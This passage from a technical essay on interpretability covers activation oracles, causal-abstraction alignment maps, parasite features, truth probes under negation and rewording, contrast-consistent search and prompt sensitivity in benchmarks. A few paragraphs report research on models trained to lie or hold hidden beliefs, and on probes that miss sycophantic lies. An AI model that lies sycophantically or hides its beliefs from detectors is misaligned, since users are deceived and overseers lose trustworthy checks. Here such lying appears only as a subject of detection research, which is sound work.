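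They also show that a verbalizer can answer wrongly even when it has extracted the relevant information. On a test of whether a model was being sycophantic, the original oracle was right half the time, no better than chance, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. Yet the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" was higher for a sycophantic case than for a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* similarly distinguishes what a state contains from what an oracle can put into words.

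Secret-word tests come closer to testing for privileged information. Developers train a word into the target model, train the model never to write it, and then ask the verbalizer to name it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) used such a test on four oracles to find out when their answers can be trusted. For free-form answers, the most reliable sign was how often 20 sampled answers agreed.

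Similarly, Bauer and colleagues' oracle named the right word 46.6% of the time. At least 8 of 10 samples agreed in 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of the answers in those cases were right. The prompt doesn't contain the word, so recovering the prompt can't by itself explain these results. A text-only baseline is still necessary because a model's text may contain clues to a word the model avoids.

Another way to cancel the effect of the prompt is to run two models on it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts an original model's states from those of a fine-tuned version, using the same generic prompts for both, so the difference comes from the fine-tuning. A verbalizer then describes that difference. The study also counted how often the verbalizer mentioned a word that a model had not been trained on. Most words rarely appeared this way, but with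 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions for models trained on other words. A high success rate on "book" is therefore weak evidence that the verbalizer got the word from the states.

### What an evaluation has to control for

For a fixed model, the hidden states are a function of the prompt, so someone who has both the model and the prompt gains no information from them. Someone who has only the prompt can learn from the hidden states which model processed it. A good evaluation therefore keeps the text the same and changes the target model.

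Suppose developers make two copies of a model and teach one that Maharani serves only seafood and the other that it serves only vegetarian food. Both copies read the prompt "Tell me about Maharani." The verbalizer, which has been taught neither fact, receives one copy's states at a time and has to say what the restaurant serves. If it answers from the prompt or its own knowledge, it will give the same answer for both copies and can be right about only one. To be reliably right about both, it has to use a difference between the states. Random guessing between the two foods would be right about both a quarter of the time, so the test needs many such pairs.

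The text-only baseline should use the same base model as the verbalizer, get the same training with text in place of hidden states, and have the same number of attempts. Otherwise the verbalizer might score higher only because it was trained to answer the questions or, like Patchscopes, had dozens of attempts. The evaluation also has to report how often the verbalizer gives each answer when that answer is wrong, since a verbalizer that often outputs "seafood" will sometimes be right by chance.

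Passing this test would show that the verbalizer reads something specific to the target. To count as privileged in Li and colleagues' sense, the information must also be unavailable to someone who asks the target. Asking either copy of the model would probably reveal what Maharani serves, so the test would need a fact that the copies have learned to conceal, as in the secret-word experiments.

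## What causal interventions show when no information is lost

Suppose an engineer adds one number to a language model's hidden state, 1 for passive sentences and 0 for active ones, without connecting it to any later layer. A probe could read the grammatical voice from this number perfectly, but the model would behave exactly as before. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar model with a number for grammatical gender. A probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe decodes.

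Researchers turned to interventions to test whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. They change part of the state, run the remaining layers, and see whether the output changes. Changing the unconnected number would have no effect, so this test gives the right answer where the probe's result is misleading. But researchers have to choose which part of the state to change, and if they can divide the state any way they like, injectivity makes interventions almost as uninformative as probes.

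### Swapping a variable between two sentences

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, test models on sentences such as the first one below. The second is invented.

| Role | Sentence | Giver | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to | named second | Juana |
| Source | Friends Omar and Lena found a coin at the park. Omar gave it to | named first | Lena |

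One algorithm for this task has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then answers with the other name.

An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on the base sentence but takes the value of this variable from the source. The algorithm now treats Juana as the giver and outputs "Kristi". The matching intervention on the model replaces the part of the base's state that holds the variable with the same part of the source's state. If the model works like the algorithm, it should also predict "Kristi".

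The variable may be spread over many numbers in the state. An alignment map is a reversible function that rewrites the state in new coordinates, so that one or more of them can hold only the variable. For example, an alignment map for a state of two numbers could send (a, b) to (a + b, a − b).

| | State | Mapped state |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (3, 1) | (4, 2) |
| Source | (2, 6) | (8, −4) |
| Base with the source's first coordinate | (5, 3) | (8, 2) |

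After the swap, one reverses the map to get the state (5, 3) and runs the rest of the model from there.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model's answer matches the algorithm's. Guessing between two names gives 50% accuracy. If the answers match for every swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the model, and researchers usually say the model implements it.

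Nobody knows the right map in advance, so the standard method, distributed alignment search, trains one on many swaps to make the model's answers match the algorithm's, without changing the model. A high score could therefore reflect what the map learned rather than what the model does.

### A map for any algorithm

This is a serious problem if the map can be any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove, under five assumptions, that for any algorithm and any network that both solve the task, some such map gives 100% accuracy.

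| Assumption | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|
| One could list the possible inputs, as one can with texts | Ensures that there are always unused states left |
| Different inputs have different states in every layer | Lets the map work out the value of any variable from the state |
| In every layer, each answer is the network's top choice for some state | Gives the map somewhere to send each swapped state |
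| The network has a coordinate for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and a spare one in every layer | Lets a swap change one variable while the spare coordinate keeps the rest |
| The network solves the task | Makes the network and the algorithm agree when there is no swap |

The map in the proof is essentially a lookup table. It assigns a code to each state that a text can produce, so that any one coordinate of the code identifies the text. Suppose the base sentence has the code (0.1, 0.1) and the source sentence has the code (0.2, 0.2). The first coordinate then holds the algorithm's variable, because 0.2 identifies the source sentence, which names the giver first.

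Swapping that coordinate into the base's code gives (0.2, 0.1), which belongs to no sentence. The code still shows that the variable came from the source and the names from the base, so the algorithm's answer must be "Kristi". The map's designer assigns the code to an unused state from which the network predicts "Kristi", and does the same for every other swap. A small enough change to a state doesn't alter the network's top prediction, so each answer has a whole region of states. Each region contains more states than there are swaps in any list, so the designer never runs out of unused ones.

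The network only has to supply states that lead to each answer, and the map does the algorithm's work.

The construction needs injectivity. If two sentences with different givers had the same state, they would have the same code, and no coordinate could hold the right value for both. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely give different texts different sets of states in every layer, assuming exact arithmetic. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies the same for the trained models it covers. They consider injectivity a sound basis for studying hidden states, but it also helps guarantee that models pass this test.

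### Networks that pass without doing the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues ran the experiments on Pythia, a family of language models available in several sizes and at many stages of training. They used reversible neural networks as the flexible alignment maps. On the sentences about giving, these maps reached 100% accuracy with randomly initialized models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

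The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, never learn the task. A flexible map could still align them with the algorithm, although less accurately after training than before. The researchers suggest that the states of small models all point in similar directions late in training, which makes the information harder to extract with the map.

The theorem does not cover these results because it assumes that the network solves the task. They are possible because every swapped state passes through the map, which can send it to a state that produces the right name even if the model would complete the original sentence incorrectly.

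The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100% before, during and after that point, so its score did not show when the model learned the task. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training. A linear map came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's.

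In a smaller experiment, the choice of map changed the conclusion about where a model stores information. A three-layer network received four short vectors and had to answer "true" if the first two were equal and the last two were too, or if neither pair was equal. With linear maps, accuracy dropped substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer keeps the two comparisons there in a usable form. With flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. Even when the network had random weights, the most flexible map scored over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

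### Whether the map works on new sentences

An obvious objection is that a lookup table explains nothing and the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn the map from a limited number of examples, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues make this point themselves and call the construction a form of extreme overfitting.

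One experiment shows that a perfect map may exist even if training doesn't find it. The algorithm tested on the four-vector task stores the first vector and does all the comparisons at the end. The theorem suggests that a perfect map exists for this algorithm, but every trained map scored about 50%. A flexible map could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy. With 1.28 million, its accuracy on the training examples was at most 55%, probably because it was too small to memorize them all.

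The reply is not enough to dismiss the results with random Pythia models, because the maps were tested on sentences that weren't in their training data. But those sentences used the same names as the training sentences, and test accuracy was low when the researchers used entirely different names in the two sets.

New names are therefore a much better test than new sentences with old names. But failure on new names counts against a map only if maps can pass this test on models that really follow the algorithm. A convincing experiment would show a map transferring to new names in a model that does the task, and a map of the same size failing to do so in a random model.

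### What linearity buys

A linear map applies the same weighted sums to every state, so it can't act as a lookup table that assigns a separate result to each swap. This rules out the construction in the proof.

The restriction may also be realistic. A transformer layer rescales the state, and its main operations then begin by multiplying it by matrices, so the model can easily read information that lies along a fixed direction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no one had yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a non-linear representation of a causal variable, although small recurrent networks do. The Pythia results also favor linear maps, since the accuracy of these maps tracked the model's ability.

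This evidence is suggestive but not decisive. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they share the intuition but can't justify it formally. They also report that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that the maps learned part of the task. A search with linear maps would miss any non-linear variables, so it can't show that models have none. Allowing flexible maps brings back the lookup-table problem. The non-linear representation dilemma is that, without assuming linearity, there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in a map in return for accuracy.

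The same trade-off arose for probes, and similar controls can help. Researchers can report accuracy for maps of increasing size and also run each map on a randomly initialized copy of the model. A small map that works on the trained model but not on the random copy is reasonable evidence, because training must have made the difference.

### When a linear map misleads

Using a linear map doesn't remove the problem completely. Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that such a map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output. They call the result a parasite feature.

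In this invented example, g is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and no later layer uses it. The model predicts "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. The alignment map sends (g, n) to (g + n, g).

| | g | n | Mapped state | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man next to the counter | −1 | −1 | (−2, −1) | is |
| The woman next to the counter | 1 | −1 | (0, 1) | is |
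| "Man" sentence with the "woman" sentence's first coordinate | −1 | 1 | (0, −1) | are |

Replacing the first coordinate with the one from the sentence about the woman makes the verb plural, as if the model used gender to choose between "is" and "are". The map causes this by turning a difference in g into a change in n. If g recorded grammatical voice instead of gender, the same swap would seem to show that the model used the wording.

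Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that such a linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. They also found one in practice for gender and verb number in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates. Rotations alone had some effect but didn't consistently align the two directions.

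Unlike the idea that English verbs agree with gender, the hypothesis in their other example is plausible. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might store a variable for carrying the one. If so, replacing that variable with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. They found a map that did this well. But when they deleted the two directions the map used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random directions left accuracy at 99.1% on average.

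The directions were enough to control the answer, but the model hardly depended on them. Deletion is therefore a useful second test, though other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for what is missing. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also compare the directions used for separating and steering. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects could also steer the verb. For the parasite features, the two directions were at right angles in the map's coordinates.

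### Identifying a prompt and affecting the prediction

One can also compare what distinguishes prompts with what affects predictions without proposing an algorithm. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, does this for last-token states in a middle layer. If δ is a small change to the state, the expected KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after it is approximately

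½ δᵀFδ

The Fisher information matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to movement in each direction. A second matrix describes the directions in which states differ between prompts.

Suppose a state has two coordinates and F = diag(99, 1). Moving the state by 0.1 along the first coordinate changes the predictions by a KL divergence of about 0.5 nats. The same movement along the second changes them by 0.005 nats. If prompts differ equally along both coordinates, the coordinates distinguish them equally well, but the model's predictions depend almost entirely on the first.

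Bell measures the overlap between the two matrices on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means they have the same shape. In the example, the first coordinate accounts for 99% of the sensitivity and 50% of the differences between prompts, and the second accounts for the remaining 1% and 50%. The overlap is √(0.99 × 0.5) + √(0.01 × 0.5), or about 0.77. In five pretrained models, the overlap was between 0.33 and 0.77, so the directions that best distinguish prompts are not simply those that matter most for prediction.

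Another experiment estimated the 128 directions to which the predictions were most sensitive. Deleting them changed the predictions by only 0.06 nats in Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-R1-14B, and by 0.20 in Qwen3-14B. Keeping only those directions changed the predictions by 5 to 10 nats.

F describes the effect of small movements of the state, so a model can be sensitive to a direction and still do without it. If the state has only a small component along that direction, deleting it moves the state very little. The deleted directions did contain information about the prompt. Across ten models, the distances between prompts along them were roughly what one would expect from any 128 directions, or about 18% of the full distance for a state of 4,096 numbers. In the larger models, then, removing some of the information that distinguishes prompts has little effect on the next word.

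Bell's results call for caution. For the three larger models, Bell estimated the directions from only 200 examples, and the set wasn't stable across separate halves of the data. The 128 directions captured over 99% of the measured sensitivity, but 200 examples can span at most 200 directions, so the figure would have been at least 64% for any model. The two replacements also remove very different amounts. In a representation with 4,096 dimensions, removing the 128 directions leaves 97% of the dimensions, while keeping only those 128 leaves 3%, so an arbitrary set of directions might give a similar contrast.

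GPT-2 models showed the opposite pattern. Deleting the 128 directions changed their predictions about twice as much as keeping only those directions. Bell attributes this to differences in architecture and training. The paper has a single author, so independent replication would be especially valuable.

Bell's main experiments suggest that the two kinds of information are also hard to separate. If prompts could be identified only from directions that didn't affect the model's predictions, adding noise there would hide the prompt without changing the predictions. With noise chosen in roughly this way on Mistral-7B, an attacker picked the right prompt out of 500 candidates 7% of the time, compared with 93–95% for other noise that disturbed the predictions equally. But the noise changed the predictions by about 7 nats, and an attacker who knew which directions were noisy could discount them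 and pick the right prompt every time. None of 1,536 noise settings both hid the prompt moderately well and kept the predictions moderately accurate. Information that identifies the prompt seems to be spread through most of the state, including the parts that the predictions depend on.

A different design can separate them further. Bell trained models whose predictions depend on only a small part of the state. A 90-million-parameter version had an overlap of about 0.2, compared with about 0.9 for an ordinary model trained on the same budget, but it was somewhat worse at predicting text.

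These measurements don't isolate the effect of wording, because the prompts also differed in subject. The number that records grammatical voice but is not connected to any later layer shows that a state can preserve information about wording that the model never uses. If a later layer gave that number a tiny weight, the number would barely affect the output. Dasgupta and colleagues' swaps between paraphrases also had small effects on the next-token probabilities. So a lossless state can contain information about wording that barely affects the model's next-token predictions.

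A sentence's exact wording may influence the model's output more later in the text, for example when someone asks the model to repeat the sentence. Measuring an intervention's effect on only the next word would miss this later influence. A test of whether a model uses wording should therefore also change the states at earlier positions and include continuations that ask for a quotation.

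## Whether stability under paraphrase is evidence of understanding

If a model represents the fact that Maharani serves vegetarian dishes, whatever carries that fact should respond in the same way to the active and passive versions of the sentence. Researchers reason in the opposite direction when they find that something in a model is stable under paraphrase and infer that the model has grasped the content. This inference is weaker because stability can have other causes.

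What is stable also matters. A hidden state is stable if it barely changes between paraphrases, a readout is stable if a probe or other function of the state gives the same output, and behavior is stable if the model gives the same answer. One of these can be stable when another is not. In the toy map with e = 1, for example, rewording changes the state but not a readout of the first number.

### Stability without understanding

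A constant map is stable under every rewording. A less trivial example is a word-count map, which records how often each word occurs and ignores word order.

| Pair of sentences | Same meaning? | Constant map | Word-count map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The restaurant is busy tonight" and "Tonight the restaurant is busy" | yes | same | same |
| "Maharani serves vegetarian dishes" and its passive | yes | same | different |
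| "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" | no | same | same |

The word-count map would score perfectly on a test that contained only rewordings like the first. The last pair is a minimal pair, two texts with almost the same wording but different meanings, and both maps fail on it. PAWS, a dataset from 2019, consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words, and only some of the pairs are paraphrases.

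Passing a test is stronger evidence that a model represents some content when models that don't represent it rarely pass. Suppose a model is equally likely to represent who bit whom or only the topic. Models of the first kind pass a paraphrase test 90% of the time, and models of the second kind pass it 80% of the time. Passing then raises the probability that the model represents who bit whom from 50% to only 53%. If the model also passes a minimal-pair test, which the first kind passes 80% of the time and the second kind 5%, the probability rises to about 95%, provided the two results are independent within each kind of model.

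### Understanding without a stable state

Understanding doesn't require the whole state to be stable under paraphrase, since someone who remembers a remark's exact wording can give the same answers as someone who heard a paraphrase. If it required exact stability, the injectivity theorem would rule out understanding in almost every model it covers, however well the model answered questions.

A stable readout isn't necessary for understanding either. A model could store a fact along one direction after affirmative sentences and along another after negated ones, and later layers could combine the two. A linear probe that read only the first direction would fail on the negated sentences, even though the model answered correctly.

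Stable behavior comes closest to being necessary for understanding, but some failures of stability don't indicate a lack of it. The right answer may depend on the wording, and a chain of small rewordings can force even a perfect classifier to change its answer somewhere along the way. But if a model often changes its answer when nothing relevant has changed, that is good evidence that it hasn't grasped the content, or at least can't apply it reliably.

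### Truth probes and negation

Most experiments on this question use truth probes, which take the hidden state after a statement and predict whether the statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained such probes on statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the method with a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model and tested the probes on negated statements. About half of these were true, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the accuracy of the best of ten probes at each of three late layers.

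| Test statements | Negated statements in training | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | none | 83% | 82% | 81% |
| The same kind of facts, negated | none | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| The same kind of facts, negated | statements about companies | 53% | 57% | 60% |

A probe whose output was unaffected by the word "not" would get about 17% of the negated facts right at the last layer, because it would misclassify every negated statement whose affirmative version it had classified correctly. The actual probes did better than that but worse than chance. The probes in the last row were trained on the affirmative version of every test statement and on hundreds of other negated statements, and they still did little better than chance.

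Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes learned a property that correlated with truth in the training data. They list candidates, such as "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". Researchers can add negations to the training set, but they can't rule out every candidate, because they can only label statements whose truth is already settled, and these tend to be easy to verify and widely believed.

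Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) show in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* how the failure depends on the layer. They trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They measured AUC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation, and 0 if every false statement outranks every true one.

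From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. One explanation is that these layers represent whether the city and the country belong together, since a match makes an affirmative statement true but a negated one false. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

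Poulis and colleagues also compared two directions, one that separates true from false regardless of negation and one that reverses when "not" appears. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the reversing one.

This doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed at late layers. Their model was older, their probes were non-linear and their training data covered more subjects, and any of these differences might have contributed to the failure. But a single failed probe is weak evidence about a whole model. The wording around a statement also matters, as Poulis and colleagues found that telling the model to assess correctness changed the direction their probes learned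 and could make probes for simple facts generalize better.

### Typos, word order and translation

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, asked whether truth stays readable when statements look less and less like ordinary text. They used ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and took statements from four datasets. One contains simple true and false sentences, and the other three pair questions with right or wrong answers. They altered the texts in five ways:

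- one to five random character errors
- stray punctuation, from every 25 characters down to every 5
- negation, which also reverses the truth label
- "Yoda speak", as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- machine translation into French and Spanish

They separated true statements from false ones with a linear probe, a small neural network, and the model's own answer when asked whether a statement was correct. Unlike Levinstein and Herrmann, they trained a new probe on each altered dataset. Their experiment therefore tests whether some probe of the same kind can still separate true from false after the change, not whether one readout is stable.

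They used the model's perplexity to measure how unfamiliar a text was. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. They then fitted a line to AUC against perplexity and reported its slope. On the simple sentences, all three methods started at an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama-3.1-8B and got worse as the text became less familiar.

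| Model, simple sentences | Neural probe | Linear probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

The decline was steeper on MMLU, a set of exam questions, where the neural probe's slope was −1.76 for Llama-3.1-8B and −5.30 for the 70-billion-parameter version. For Llama-3.1-8B, the slope was steeper on high-school world history questions (−2.04) than on sociology questions (−0.57), but the history questions were about ten times as long.

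The size of the decline is hard to judge from these numbers. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardized, but with one predictor a fully standardized slope is a correlation, which can't go below −1. If the unit is percentage points of AUC per point of perplexity, a slope of −1.76 means that AUC falls by about 18 points when perplexity rises from 10 to 20. Comparing slopes between models would then require care, because a larger model usually has lower perplexity on all text, and the same loss of AUC over a narrower range of perplexity would give it a steeper slope.

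A slope near zero is also ambiguous. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of sizes because its AUC started at 0.59 and could fall only slightly before reaching chance. The linear probe's slope for Gemma-3-4B is 0.00 or −0.00 on all four datasets. This could mean either that the model's representation of truth is perfectly stable or that the probe never separated true statements from false ones.

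Two kinds of change didn't fit the pattern. Translation hardly raised perplexity but reduced AUC more than its perplexity would predict. Negation had no effect on either kind of trained probe, although the models' own answers got worse. Haller and colleagues take this to show that the failure on negation lies in the trained probe, not in the representation. Their result is compatible with Levinstein and Herrmann's, because a probe trained only on negated statements can use a reversed direction, which isn't possible for a probe that has to handle both negated and affirmative statements.

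### Fragile knowledge or fragile cues

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge itself is shallow and tied to familiar phrasing. The models' own answers are the best evidence for this, because they involve no trained probe. The MMLU results also support the conclusion, since the decline was just as steep for questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly in their original form.

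Alternatively, the probes may have relied on surface cues. True statements may contain more familiar combinations of words than false ones, and a probe could detect this familiarity. Typos would then disrupt the cue without affecting the knowledge encoded in the model. Training a new probe on the altered text doesn't rule this out, because the new probe may also rely on the cues that remain.

Some of the decline may have simpler causes. Five random errors in a short sentence can make a name unrecognizable, so the change doesn't always preserve the meaning, and people would do worse too. The researchers also chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. If a model needs more layers to work out a garbled sentence, the sentence's truth might be easy to read a few layers later.

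The table gives some support to each side. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the accuracy of the model's answers declined faster than that of the probes, which fits the fragile-knowledge reading. For the 70-billion version, the probes declined much faster than the answers, and the same was true on the other three datasets. If its answers started out about as accurate as the probes, the largest model retained much of the knowledge that the probes no longer detected. The fragile-knowledge reading therefore seems weakest for this model, which had the steepest decline.

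None of the five changes is an ordinary paraphrase. Haller and colleagues say that less common but natural reformulations would be a better test, but that these are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning. So the study shows that unusual text makes truth harder to read, but it gives little evidence about ordinary paraphrases such as "serves" and "are served by".

### Standards for belief

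Understanding a statement is different from believing it, but wording poses the same problem for belief probes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for a representation to count as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readout is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer |
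| Coherence | Its outputs are consistent with each other, including across negations and conjunctions |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects |
| Use | The model relies on it to decide what to output |

Paraphrase stability is a kind of coherence, which Herrmann and Levinstein call semantic coherence. Their example is the pair "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". A method that extracts different beliefs from these two sentences measures something about the sentences instead of what they describe. Semantic coherence requires the extracted beliefs to match, but the model's whole internal state need not be the same.

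Some researchers argue that no single standard is enough to show that a probe tracks truth. A probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" would give answers about as coherent as one that tracks "this is true", and its answers would also stay the same when a sentence is reworded. A paraphrase test therefore can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for popular opinion.

Tests of uniformity have had mixed results. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), linear probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four in Llama-3.3-70B. But they failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. The paper points out that a probe's failure to generalize doesn't prove that no general direction exists.

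*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. The models' written reasoning confirmed that they held these beliefs. Every detector based on hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models simply instructed to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there. A model's belief and its public claim can both stay stable under paraphrase, so telling them apart requires cases like these, where they disagree.

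### Consistency as a training signal

One can also train a probe on consistency alone, without any truth labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS, for this purpose. It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe reads the hidden state of each and outputs probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimizes the average of

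loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term penalizes assigning 0.5 to everything.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to have this structure. The last two rows show the difficulty, because "yes" and "no" are both possible answers to every question. A probe could output (1, 0) when the question has an even number of letters and (0, 1) when it has an odd number. Its loss would be zero on every question, even though its output doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Any other yes-or-no feature of the question would work equally well.

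In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove this for every such feature. They also prove that, with a small correction to the loss, any CCS probe can be converted into one that has the same loss but classifies the questions in any other chosen way. If the map from inputs to the model's states is injective, each of these probes can be computed from the state. The theorems don't show that these probes are simple or that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments.

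They took movie reviews and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In another version, the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes also performed poorly, with only 50–57% accuracy despite a very low loss. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe was mostly detecting the word "not".

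One could try to repair the method by adding a penalty for giving two wordings of a question different outputs. This would exclude the letter-counting probe, and also the banana probe if the paraphrases swapped the random words. It wouldn't exclude the probe that tracks Alice's opinion, because rewording the prompt doesn't change what she thinks. Farquhar and colleagues argue more generally that a language model probably represents the beliefs of many people and groups, and that each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own.

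Paraphrases would still help show what the Alice probe detects. Farquhar and colleagues note that it might only detect whether the word for Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt. Replacing "Alice thinks it is positive" with "Alice loved it" would test this, because a word-matching probe would fail on the new prompt, while a probe for her opinion should still work.

### How prompt wording changes answers

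Many studies report that models' test scores vary widely with the wording of the prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) cites work that attributes up to half of the variance in a model's performance to prompt changes that preserve meaning. If that were right, most models would fail a paraphrase test of behavior.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this variation comes from how researchers score the answers. Some automatic methods compare the probabilities of the answer options without letting the model write a reply. Others require exact wording, so a correct answer phrased differently loses credit. A new prompt can change the form of a reply but not its content, and these methods count that as a change in ability.

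They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark and had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each reply matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under automatic scoring, a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (They also give the range with the judge as 17 points, which is impossible with 12 templates and so small a deviation. It may be a slip for 1.7.)

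The table shows the average rank correlation between model rankings under different templates. The last column instead shows the share of questions on which a single model was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12, based on 50 questions per benchmark that people checked.

| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, automatic scoring | Ranking agreement, judge | Same verdict under all 12 templates |
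|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

MATH is a useful check because its automatic scoring already recognizes equivalent formulas. The judge made no difference there, which is good evidence that crude scoring exaggerates sensitivity to wording.

A model's average accuracy can stay the same across templates even if the verdicts on individual questions change. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with each of two templates, up to 40 verdicts could differ, because it could be right about different questions each time. Over all six benchmarks, people gave the same verdict under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions, so on the other 27% at least one template changed whether the answer was right. The models always chose the most likely token, so chance in sampling doesn't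 explain the changes. But with 12 templates, even rare changes can affect many questions. If each template independently had a 2.6% chance of changing the verdict, 27% of questions would be affected.

The templates also changed only the instructions and the answer format, not the question. They test whether a model can follow differently worded instructions, and only indirectly whether it recognizes the same content in different words.

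A model used as a judge can itself be sensitive to paraphrase. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models chose the better of two responses under two prompts intended to be equivalent. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both prompts for 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so for 7. A result of 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that small changes to a judge's prompt could shift its alignment score by 1 to 5 percentage points, while changing the randomness of its output shifted the score by at most 0.6. But one of those prompt changes removed an instruction to "default to 1.0", which changed the prompt's meaning. These judges also had harder tasks than comparing a reply with a known answer, and Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge with a different judge. Their main finding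 probably holds, but a study that uses a judge should reword the judge's prompt as well.

### A joint test

A better test combines several requirements, so that a system that meets one for the wrong reason fails another. Suppose an engineer trains a linear probe on texts about two restaurants, Maharani and Lotus, one of which serves vegetarian food and the other seafood. The probe has to output "yes" if Maharani is the vegetarian one. Every training text contains the sentence "Maharani serves vegetarian food and Lotus serves seafood", or the same sentence with the names swapped, along with varying details about the street and the weather.

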